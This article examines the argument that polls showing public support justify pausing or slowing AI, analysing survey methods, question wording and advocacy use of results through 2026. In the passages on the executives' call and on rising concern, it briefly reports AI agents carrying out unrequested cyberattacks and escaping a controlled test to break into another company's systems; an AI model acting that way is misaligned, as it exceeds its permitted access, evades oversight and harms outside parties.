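# The argument from public opinion polls for pausing or slowing AI

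## The argument and the polls it relies on

The argument from public opinion polls is a case for slowing or pausing the development of AI. Its advocates cite surveys, most of them American, in which majorities favour a slower pace or a halt, and infer that a government imposing either would have a public mandate. Campaign groups, think tanks and some scientists have made this argument since 2023. By autumn 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were also calling for a slower pace, though for other reasons.

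Pollsters have asked about three policies with similar names. A slowdown makes AI capabilities advance less quickly without halting the work. A pause halts some kinds of development for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition, such as proof of safety. A ban prohibits a class of systems, such as AI smarter than humans, with no set end. Advocates often cite poll answers about a slowdown to support a pause.

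### The premises and the conclusions

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. When pollsters ask, majorities favour slowing or pausing AI development.
2. Those answers express real preferences about the policy proposed.
3. A technology that puts everyone at risk needs the public's consent.
4. So a pause has democratic legitimacy, the standing a policy has when the people who must live under it have authorized it.

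Surveys can test the claims about majorities and real preferences, but no poll can settle the claim about consent, which is a moral one. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that campaigns for an international halt, defends this claim in its *FAQ* by inviting the reader onto an imagined test flight of a new airplane whose engineers see a 14% chance of a crash. With AI, the group writes, everyone is already boarding. (The 14% is the average that AI researchers gave in a survey for the chance of a very bad outcome. Their median was 5%.) A passenger can refuse a flight, but nobody can opt out of a technology that might endanger the whole population, so consent would have to be collective. An opponent can accept this and still argue that the public consents through elections and legislatures, as it does to other shared risks, and that a survey is no substitute.

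People who use the argument tend to conflate three conclusions that need different support. The most modest is that a pause would be legitimate, in the sense that a government that imposed one would not be overriding its citizens. A government could accept this conclusion and still decide against a pause.

The claim that governments should impose a pause is much stronger. It requires another premise about when a government must do what a majority wants. It also requires reason to think that the government could enforce the pause and that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, including that of other countries continuing to develop AI.

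The remaining conclusion is that companies lack a mandate, or sufficient public authorization, to go on as they are. It needs less support from the polls than the other conclusions do. If building the technology requires public consent, a public that is evenly split or has no opinion has not given it, so the companies lack a mandate even where no majority wants a pause. But this conclusion depends most on the moral premise, since firms in most industries release products without seeking any permission beyond what the law requires. It also leaves the remedy open, because licensing or compulsory testing might address the complaint just as well as a halt would.

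None of these conclusions shows that a pause would be wise, because a majority can authorize a mistake or oppose a sensible policy. Whether a pause would help depends on how large the risks are, what researchers would do with the extra time, and whether rivals would also stop. Respondents may have views on these questions, but polling them does not establish the answers.

### From the open letter to the Statement on Superintelligence

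The moral part of the argument came before the polls, in the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Later advocates have built on a sentence that follows a series of questions about whether to automate all jobs and risk losing control of civilization: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." More than 30,000 people had signed the letter within a year, according to *The Pause Letter* (2024) by Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director.

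In the letter, the institute objected to who was deciding, but it cited no polls or other evidence of what everyone else wanted. The letter also gave the public no part in deciding when the pause should end. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write safety protocols while policymakers built up regulation.

That evidence came in the summer with *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the launch press release of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank founded by Daniel Colson. AIPI had commissioned a survey in July 2023 in which 72% of voters preferred slower AI development and 8% preferred faster. The institute wrote that this majority gave politicians an incentive to support slowdown policies. PauseAI, which announced its first protest, outside OpenAI, in May 2023, also started collecting surveys. By 2024 its *Polls &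 surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* listed American and British results on a general slowdown, a six-month pause, a treaty against smarter-than-human AI and proof of safety before release, all under one heading on regulation.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made public support part of the policy itself. Its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, to stay in place until there is broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Because the prohibition would lapse once both conditions held, it is a pause on one class of systems, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, denied that it was a ban. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures by 22 October. The statement does not specify how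 to measure buy-in or how much would count as strong.

In a poll released alongside the statement, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the current version of the institute's announcement, quotes Aguirre making the consent argument: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He added that the institute had asked, and that people found it unacceptable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The figure seems to come from the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development. If so, the 95% includes everyone who chose any other answer, which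 is a much weaker position than opposing a race.

### How the campaigners use the polls

In the *Theory of Change* on its current website, PauseAI says that a lack of public support is not why there is no pause yet, because "by far most people already want AI to be slowed down". It instead blames competition between companies and countries, a lack of urgency, and human psychology. But PauseAI proposes halting frontier AI development (work on the most advanced general-purpose systems) worldwide until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Support for a slowdown is weaker evidence of support for a halt than PauseAI implies. The AI Policy Institute's July 2023 survey shows this gap. Only about half of the voters surveyed backed a legally mandated pause on AI research, and a quarter opposed it, according to the institute's second release on the survey.

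When the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) launched, it said that the field lacked an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it meant to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Its homepage now describes its work as "independent research and polling" that gives policymakers and the media rigorous analysis. The homepage also gives the share of people who prefer slower development as 82%, compared with 72% in the 2023 release, though the share who prefer speeding up is 8% in both. The homepage's figures on concern and on trust in executives match the 2023 survey exactly, so 82% is most likely a copying error and 72% is the figure to use.

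The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has also changed its reading of public opinion. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on a survey from June of that year, presents voters as preferring mandatory safety standards to either an outright ban or no regulation. AIPI's most recent work therefore supports regulation more directly than it supports a halt.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) commissioned the 2023 survey from the polling company YouGov. By 2026 AIPI was designing and running its own questionnaires, with respondents from Cint, a marketplace for online survey panels. AIPI says that when YouGov repeated some of its questions word for word in 2023, the results were very similar. In a fundraising appeal, AIPI listed two grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, of $200,000 and $1.435 million, along with gifts from individuals. It warned that without more funding, "industry-funded narratives"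 would meet less resistance.

A poll isn't wrong just because its sponsor has an interest in the result, and AIPI publishes the wording of its questions so anyone can check them. But the sponsor chooses what to ask and which answer to put in the headline. Other advocacy groups use polls in the same way. Public Citizen, a consumer organization, tells lawmakers who side with the industry that they are "on the wrong side of public opinion" in its memo *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026).

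### The executives' call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments.

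Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who had also signed the 2023 letter, endorsed the call the same day. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise the call was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the firms they govern. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

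Amodei asked for a slowdown. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and that the idea of a pause had made little sense in 2023, when systems were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he accepts something close to the consent premise, since he wrote in September that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation.

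The companies' change of position does not answer the complaint that they lack a mandate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's plan leaves the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can levy heavy fines. He argued that an evaluator at Anthropic would either draw a salary from people invested in the company or earn so much less than the staff that they would end up applying for a job there. However, Anthropic has not proposed only voluntary oversight. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, its policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the same day for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models.

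### How a poll is made

Pollsters recruit people for online surveys in two main ways. For a probability panel, the pollster selects people at random from the population. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on survey methods, Courtney Kennedy says that Pew draws home addresses at random from a list covering the whole United States and writes to them; nobody can sign up uninvited. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who usually join for small rewards. Both AIPI surveys, the one by YouGov and the one through Cint, used opt-in panels.

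Volunteers seldom match the population, so the pollster weights the answers. If graduates make up 40% of a sample but 35% of the country, each graduate counts as 35/40, or 0.875 of a person, and everyone else as 65/60, or about 1.08. AIPI weighted its 2026 sample by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The pollster also publishes toplines, which are the exact questions with the overall percentages. These are safer to cite than a press release. For example, AIPI's first release gives the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in its opening lines and 86% in its list of findings.

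The margin of error expresses how far chance alone could move a result because the pollster asked some people and not others. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% confidence level, it is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half, and there the formula shrinks to 0.98/√n. With the 1,001 respondents of July 2023 that makes 0.98/31.64, or about 3.1 percentage points.

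AIPI reported a margin of 3.3 points because weighting adds uncertainty. When some answers count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people. By the same formula, a simple random sample of about 880 would give a margin of 3.3 points, so weighting had roughly the same effect as losing 120 respondents. The 2026 survey needed much heavier weighting. It had 1,007 respondents, but its margin of 4.2 points is what a simple random sample of only about 540 would give.

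Sampling error is too small to cast serious doubt on the main 2023 finding. A margin of 3.3 points around 72% gives a range of 68.7% to 75.3%, far above half. But the margin is calculated on the assumption that the weighted volunteers resemble a random sample of the population, and it does not measure whether they do. If people who join survey panels feel differently about technology from other people, and the difference is not explained by age, education or vote, weighting will not remove it.

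Some respondents also answer carelessly or dishonestly to collect the reward, and Kennedy warns that people can now use AI to do this in bulk. These respondents tend to say "yes" or "approve" whatever the question. That would inflate support for a pause when pollsters ask whether people support one, but would matter less when they ask people to choose between faster and slower AI development. Kennedy, whose employer runs a probability panel, still grants that opt-in polls can come close to probability polls in measuring what all adults think about a topic. Opt-in polls are less accurate for young adults, so breakdowns by age deserve more suspicion than national totals. Probability polls can also be inaccurate when pollsters weight them badly.

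The margin of error also doesn't reflect how the question's wording affected the answers, or whether respondents had thought about AI policy before the pollster raised it. Surveying ten times as many people would have cut the simple margin from 3.1 points to about 1, but it would not have reduced any of these other sources of error.

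## What national polls have found since 2023

When national pollsters ask about the speed of AI, they mostly ask whether it is advancing too quickly. They less often ask whether anyone should slow it down, and very rarely ask about a halt. Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to intervene, so a majority who say it is moving too fast is weaker evidence of public support for a pause than a majority who say they want one.

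### The pace of AI

In a July 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), 72% of voters preferred slower AI development, 8% preferred faster development, and the remaining 20% chose neither. Advocates have cited this early result more than most.

The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development*, published the week of the release, also gives the 82% figure that appears on AIPI's homepage. That figure may have been confused with another result, because 82% of voters also said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. But the Examiner story includes numbers missing from AIPI's press release, such as the 13% who did trust executives, so the reporter probably had fuller results. The mistake could therefore be in the press release rather than on the homepage. The release gives 72% twice, and the lower figure is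 safer to cite. With either figure, voters who wanted slower development outnumbered those who wanted it faster by at least nine to one.

By 2026 several large pollsters were asking about the pace of AI. On 9–11 May, YouGov asked 1,549 adult citizens from its opt-in panel, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" as part of the regular survey it runs for The Economist, and 71% said it was moving too fast (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) also gives 71% for the same survey on 2–5 October, three weeks after the executives' call for a slower pace.

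The May and October results are not comparable, so they do not show whether the call changed anyone's mind. The May poll did not offer "don't know" as an answer. In October, 7% said they did not know when YouGov asked, "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" The October figure also covers registered voters, while the May figure covers all adult citizens.

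The Economist/YouGov survey of 29 May to 1 June is a better starting point because its wording was almost the same as October's. In it, 65% said "too quickly", down six points from three weeks earlier, and 12% said "don't know". In late July, YouGov found 63% saying "too quickly".

Other pollsters offer a check on these numbers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey of American adults. In March, the polling company Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people on web panels nearly the same question as the early May poll. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, which asked whether AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, not fast enough or at about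 the right pace.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Too fast (%) | About right (%) | Too slow (%) | Don't know (%) | Too fast, leaving out don't knows (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 Feb | Adults, probability panel | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 | 75 |
| Blue Rose Research, March | 6,594, web panels | 57 | 26 | 2 | 15 | 67 |
| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens, opt-in | 71 | 27 | 2 | not offered | 71 |
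| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens, opt-in | 65 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 74 |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | Americans, opt-in | 63 | 24 | 2 | 11 | 71 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 Sept | 2,140 adults, probability panel | 64 | 27 | 8 | about 1 | 65 |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 Oct | 1,381 registered voters, opt-in | 71 | 21 | 1 | 7 | 76 |

The last column is the "too fast" share divided by the share who gave an opinion. For the late May survey, that is 65/88, or 74%. This assumes that people who don't know would have split like everyone else, which may be wrong. But it turns the apparent fall during May into a small rise, from 71% to 74%, which suggests the fall came from offering people a way to say they had no view.

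The rise from 65% to 71% in the autumn is a little more than chance would usually produce. The two polls have margins of error of 3.5 and 3.4 points, so the margin on the change between them is √(3.5² + 3.4²), or about 4.9 points. Among people with an opinion, however, the rise is only from 74% to 76%. Registered voters tend to follow the news more closely than other adults, so a sample of them should contain fewer people without a view. The September headlines may also have persuaded some undecided people.

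Even a clear rise in worry by October would be hard to attribute to the executives, because people had other reasons for concern. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of human extinction.

The agreement between panels matters more for the argument than the change over time. Pew's probability panel and YouGov's volunteers gave almost the same answers in February and late May, with 63% and 65% saying "too quickly" and 19% and 22% saying "about the right pace". AP-NORC, which also uses a probability panel, got 64%. These figures should be further apart if people who join survey panels for rewards felt very differently about AI from the rest of the population, so opt-in polling does not explain why a majority says AI is moving too fast.

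### Whether to slow down

*Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos online survey of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay. In the survey, 55% said slowing down AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and 32% were unsure or did not answer. The margin of error was three points, so the result is a majority, though a smaller one than most pollsters find when they ask about the pace of AI development.

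According to Lange, 69% of these respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Nearly a third still took no side.

Ipsos also asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Safety was chosen by 73% and staying ahead by 23%. Only 55% called a slowdown a good thing, so at least 18% of the sample chose safety without endorsing a slowdown. Some of these people may believe that companies can make AI safe at the current speed, and others may not have known what a slowdown would involve.

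Polls can find more support for slowing AI when they offer no neutral option. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% of Americans in that year's Axios Harris poll wanted companies to take their time over AI and avoid errors, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to move fast, even if that led to mistakes. The two answers add up to 100%, so everyone had to pick a side, and the slow option was presented as the way to get AI right. The result is good evidence that people value care over speed in a product, but weaker evidence of what they want from government, which the question didn't mention.

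### A pause on advanced AI

The survey most directly about a pause is the one the Future of Life Institute commissioned before the Statement on Superintelligence. Bryson Gillette, the polling firm that ran it, describes the method in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm interviewed 2,000 adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. It states that it selected all respondents at random but does not say from what list, so the survey is hard to class as either a probability or an opt-in poll. The stated margin of error, 2.2 points, is what the formula for a simple random sample gives (0.98/√2000), so it makes no allowance for weighting.

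Respondents read a description of each technology before rating its benefits and risks. Expert-level AI was defined as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the description of superhuman AI, respondents also read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, that proponents expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. The answers therefore come from people who had just read a short briefing that most Americans have not seen.

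The headline result of the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is that 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Respondents rated several approaches separately and could support as many as they liked, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Since the two figures total 137%, at least 37% of respondents must have supported both.

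Taken literally, the two policies conflict, since one lets development continue and the other stops it. Many respondents probably wanted caution in general and agreed with whatever sounded careful. The ranking also suggests this. Bryson Gillette lists the three most popular approaches as heavy regulation, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that of software. The pause was not among them, so it had no more support than treating advanced AI like software, which companies can usually release without anyone's approval. The institute left the software result out of its summary.

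Respondents also had to choose a single view on how each technology should be developed. These answers are more useful because nobody could agree with everything. On expert-level AI, 17% said nobody should ever develop it and 40% said development should wait until it is proven safe and controllable. On superhuman AI, 64% chose one of these two answers, which matches the pause result by coincidence. That total includes the 30% of respondents who wanted it never developed, leaving about 34% who would wait for proof of safety.

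So most of each majority favours something like a pause, with a condition for ending it. Only a minority supports a permanent ban, even on superhuman AI. Among respondents, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 64% considered the highest-rated risk, systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways, a good reason not to.

The 5% that the institute describes as supporting the status quo of fast, unregulated development comes from the same question. These respondents chose developing the technology "as quickly as possible". Another answer was to develop it through normal business processes, which arguably better describes how companies work now. Bryson Gillette classes people who gave either answer as "bought in", and its respondent profiles put this group at 17% for expert-level AI and 16% for superhuman AI. (Its executive summary puts the expert-level group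 at just under one in ten, which does not match.) By the profiles, those who support letting companies carry on are still a small minority, but about three times the 5% in the institute's headline.

### Why concern is not support for a pause

Many of the polls that advocates collect measure worry about AI or a wish for regulation, both of which are widespread. The Washington Examiner reported that in AIPI's 2023 survey, 62% of voters were mainly concerned about AI, 21% were mainly excited and 16% were neutral, while 56% favoured regulation by a federal agency and 14% did not. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that 71% worried about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, 67% expected consequences that people could not control, and 68% wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety.

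A person could give any of these answers without supporting a pause. Someone who fears losing a job might want retraining or unemployment insurance, and someone who fears fraud might want stricter penalties. A regulator could require testing while companies kept developing new models.

Worry about AI and support for slowing it also do not always go together in the polls. YouGov (2026) found in early May that 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs their families depend on, and that young adults worried about this more than older people did. Yet they were the least likely to think AI was moving too fast: 64% did, against 79% of people aged 65 and over. If job fears drove opinion about pace, young adults should have been the most likely to think so. In AIPI's survey, 72% of voters preferred slower development but only 62% were mainly concerned about AI,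 so at least a tenth wanted it to slow down without being mainly worried about it.

People can also think AI is advancing too quickly without sharing the campaigners' main fear. In AIPI's survey, 76% of voters believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. But when The Economist/YouGov asked in late May 2026 about the claim that everyone on earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. The second claim is very different because it concerns a certainty rather than a possibility. In the same Economist/YouGov survey, 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, so most people who hold that view do not accept the strongest argument for stopping. YouGov (2026) also found in that survey that about as many people expected AI to affect them personally for the better (37%) as for the worse (35%).

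General attitudes toward AI are also harder to measure than views on its pace. In Blue Rose's March survey, 44% were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% were pessimistic. Two months later, YouGov asked about AI's long-term impact on society and found 25% optimistic and 51% pessimistic. The difference in wording may explain much of the gap. Evidence that the public dislikes AI therefore depends on which poll is cited, but both surveys found that most people think AI is moving too fast.

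### What has changed and what has not

The most consistent result is that few people want AI to go faster. In the table, the share who say it is moving too slowly is 1% or 2% in most polls and never exceeds 8%. AIPI found in 2023 that 8% wanted to speed it up. Among the public, the main alternative to slowing down is keeping the current pace. Hendrix found that in five national polls in 2026, including those by CBS, Quinnipiac and Fox, 55% to 77% said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

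The 72% of July 2023 and the 71% of October 2026 don't show that opinion was stable, because they come from different questions. AIPI asked whether people preferred slower development, while YouGov asked them to judge the current speed. Questions that pollsters have repeated word for word are a better guide to change, and the answers show concern growing somewhat. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults who think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, and the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who think AI is having a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39% between August and September 2026, but a change that small could be chance.

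The clearest change is a widening gap between the parties. In AIPI's 2023 survey, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought it possible that AI would endanger human existence. In The Economist/YouGov series on the pace of AI, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" by nine points in early May 2026, five in late May and 12 in July. By October the gap was 23 points, with 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans saying so. Each of these gaps is a rough estimate because each party makes up only part of the sample. But AP-NORC found a similar gap of 22 points in late September, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, using a different panel and counting independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

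The gap between the parties has widened since July because the share rose by 14 points among Democrats and only three among Republicans. Independents moved from 65% to 74%. The timing fits a partisan explanation, because President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September and Democratic candidates attacked his resistance to regulation before the midterm elections. Republicans did not respond by deciding that the pace was fine. They were more divided on what companies should do, and in the CBS poll only 41% wanted AI companies to slow down or stop.

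## How much the answers depend on the wording

The share of Americans who want AI developed more slowly or more carefully ranges from a third to about four-fifths, depending on the poll. The pollsters reached different people on different dates and asked about different policies. They also phrased their questions in ways that can raise or lower that share.

Survey researchers were already studying the effects of question wording in the 1940s. Schuman and Presser (1977) ran experiments on choices that every questionnaire writer faces, such as whether to use agree/disagree statements and whether to include a middle alternative. The best method is a split-ballot experiment, in which the pollster divides a sample at random and gives each group a different wording. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so any gap in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

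A leading question gives respondents a reason to favour only one side. Respondents also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, especially if they know little about the subject, which is called acquiescence. A middle option, such as "about the right pace", draws people away from both sides. Kalton and Schuman (1982) reviewed the research on balanced questions, acquiescence and middle options in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*.

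In Britain, YouGov ran two experiments to measure how large these effects can be. When it asked neutrally whether the country should leave the European Convention on Human Rights, 20% said it should. In another random group, 38% agreed with leaving when the statement included the claim that this would give the country better control over who comes in. Asking people to agree or disagree made less difference. Between 22% and 24% agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, but 17% said "too little" when they could also choose "too much" or "about the right amount". The last version also offered a middle option, so the tendency to agree with statements may not explain the whole gap of five to seven points.

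### The 2023 experiment on a six-month pause

On 3 April 2023, 12 days after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". YouGov first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". Of the respondents, 69% supported a pause, including 41% who supported it strongly.

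That question was leading, since it gave only the signatories' side. After criticism in the media and online, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April and gave each respondent one of three wordings at random. One had no introduction, one repeated the original, and one added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that had "enormous social and economic benefits". YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect.

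Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked a similar question on 14 April. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated national opinion from the answers of 2,444 adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

| Poll, April 2023 | What respondents read first | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Neither (%) | Support among those taking a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
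| YouGov, 3 April | The letter and its fears | 69 | 13 | 18 | 84 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nothing | 57 | 22 | 21 | 72 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its fears | 61 | 19 | 20 | 76 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its critics | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April | Technology leaders for and against | 51 | 25 | 24 | 67 |

Each of the three groups in YouGov's experiment had only about 333 people, so the margin of error is about 5.3 points for one group and about 7.5 points for the difference between two. The four-point gap between no introduction and the original wording could therefore be due to chance, but the real effect could also be as large as about 11 points. The experiment rules out an effect as large as the 18 points in YouGov's question about leaving the human rights convention. It also shows that the majority for a pause did not depend on the one-sided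 introduction, because 57% (58% in some summaries) supported a pause without it.

The experiment cannot explain why support fell from 69% to 61% between two polls that used identical wording. The margin of error on this drop is about 5.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. YouGov pointed out that it ran the first poll soon after the letter appeared. For the second poll, it also changed the population from adults to adult citizens and put the pause question after questions about nine possible causes of human extinction. Those questions may have made AI seem less urgent, because nuclear weapons and world war worried more people than AI did, though thinking about extinction might also raise support for a pause.

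A later survey makes it less likely that support simply faded with the news. The Sentience Institute, a research group that tracks attitudes to AI, surveyed 1,099 adults between May and July 2023 for its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) series. The survey repeated YouGov's original question word for word (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). Support was back at 69% (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), and 66% still supported a pause when the question gave only the critics' argument. The same people answered both questions, though, and may have wanted to be consistent.

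Rethink Priorities' lower figure is also hard to explain. Elsey and Moss suggest that their framing was more neutral, but YouGov's balanced version got almost as much support as its one-sided version. Elsey and Moss also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, and another 4% said they didn't know. But about 20% of YouGov's respondents took no side even without a neutral answer, so that option can explain only a few points of the difference. Elsey and Moss attributed the opposing case to "other technology leaders", who may have carried more weight than YouGov's unnamed critics. Prolific's volunteers may also differ from YouGov's. In all five versions, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by at least two to one.

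### Stopping or slowing in September 2026

Two polls taken eight days apart in September 2026 differ much more. Quinnipiac found that 77% of adults wanted AI companies to stop or slow down, while a CBS News/YouGov poll found 55%. Hendrix reprints both questions.

| Answer | Quinnipiac, 24–27 Sept, 1,202 adults (%) | CBS/YouGov, 16–18 Sept, 2,051 adults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 30 | 12 |
| Slow down | 47 | 43 |
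| Keep the current pace | 14 | 37 |
| Speed up | 5 | 7 |
| Don't know or no answer | 4 | not reported |

The polls have margins of error of 3.5 and 2.5 points, so the margin on the difference between them is √(3.5² + 2.5²), or about 4.3 points. The 22-point gap is about five times that margin, and 18 of those points come from people who said "stop".

The most likely reason for the gap is that Quinnipiac attached a condition to both cautious answers. They said that companies should stop, or slow down, developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated". CBS offered "stop development" without giving a reason or an end point. Quinnipiac was in effect asking about a pause, while the CBS answer was closer to a ban, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in how people feel about the two policies.

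But Quinnipiac's condition was also leading. It gave people a reason to stop or slow down and no reason to carry on. There was no answer for people who wanted companies to keep their current pace while someone evaluated safety, which is roughly how mandatory testing would work.

Other differences prevent a firm conclusion about the cause:

- Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", and CBS about AI research and development in general.
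- Quinnipiac asked which answer came closest to the respondent's thinking, while CBS asked what companies should do about speed.
- Quinnipiac usually interviews people by telephone, while YouGov's panel members answer online. People may be readier to choose a cautious answer when speaking to an interviewer.
- CBS polled within a week of Amodei's call for a slower pace, and Quinnipiac a week later, after more news coverage.

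A split-ballot experiment that added or removed only the words about safety would show how much they matter.

Neither poll found a majority for stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) states in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. An advocate can cite Quinnipiac's 77% for slowing or stopping, but only 30% chose a pause. The majorities for a pause in 2023 do not contradict this, because YouGov asked people only whether they supported or opposed a single proposal, which was limited to six months and some kinds of AI. Many people who prefer a slowdown may still accept a short pause.

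### Agree/disagree questions and middle options

The AI Policy Institute's own questions from 2023 show support falling as the proposal becomes stricter. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a summary by a research group that studies the future of AI, lists the results side by side:

| What respondents favoured | Support (%) | Other side (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Going "slowly and deliberately" rather than speeding up | 82 | 8 |
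| Slowing development and deployment rather than quickening them | 72 | 12 |
| Seeing AI progress "stopped or significantly slowed" | 62 | 26 |
| A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49 | 25 |

The list probably also explains why AIPI has published both 72% and 82% as the share who prefer slower development. The two figures appear to come from different questions, so the 82% on its homepage is not a copying error. AIPI's press release seems to have paired the 72% from one question with the 8% from the other.

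Neither of the top two questions in the table had a middle option. Public First, a polling company, offered one in 2023, and 39% of its respondents wanted AI development to continue at around the same pace, while 33% wanted it slower and 11% wanted it faster. AI Impacts does not give the exact question. This is the clearest case in which slowing down was not the most popular answer, although three times as many respondents chose it as chose speeding up.

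Most of the 2026 polls offered a middle option and still found that most people thought AI was moving too fast. The 2023 AIMS survey let people say that the pace was fine or that they were not sure, and 49% said it was too fast. Pew offered similar answers in February 2026, and 63% said it was too fast. The pollsters used different panels, but the rise is large enough to suggest that concern about pace has grown.

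Two results from the AIMS survey of 1,099 people also seem contradictory, but Pauketat and colleagues calculated them differently. They reported that 49% thought AI development was too fast, while 71% supported government regulation that slows it down. The 49% is a share of all respondents, including the 19% who were not sure, while the 71% is a share of those with an opinion. Leaving out unsure respondents raises the 49% to about 60%.

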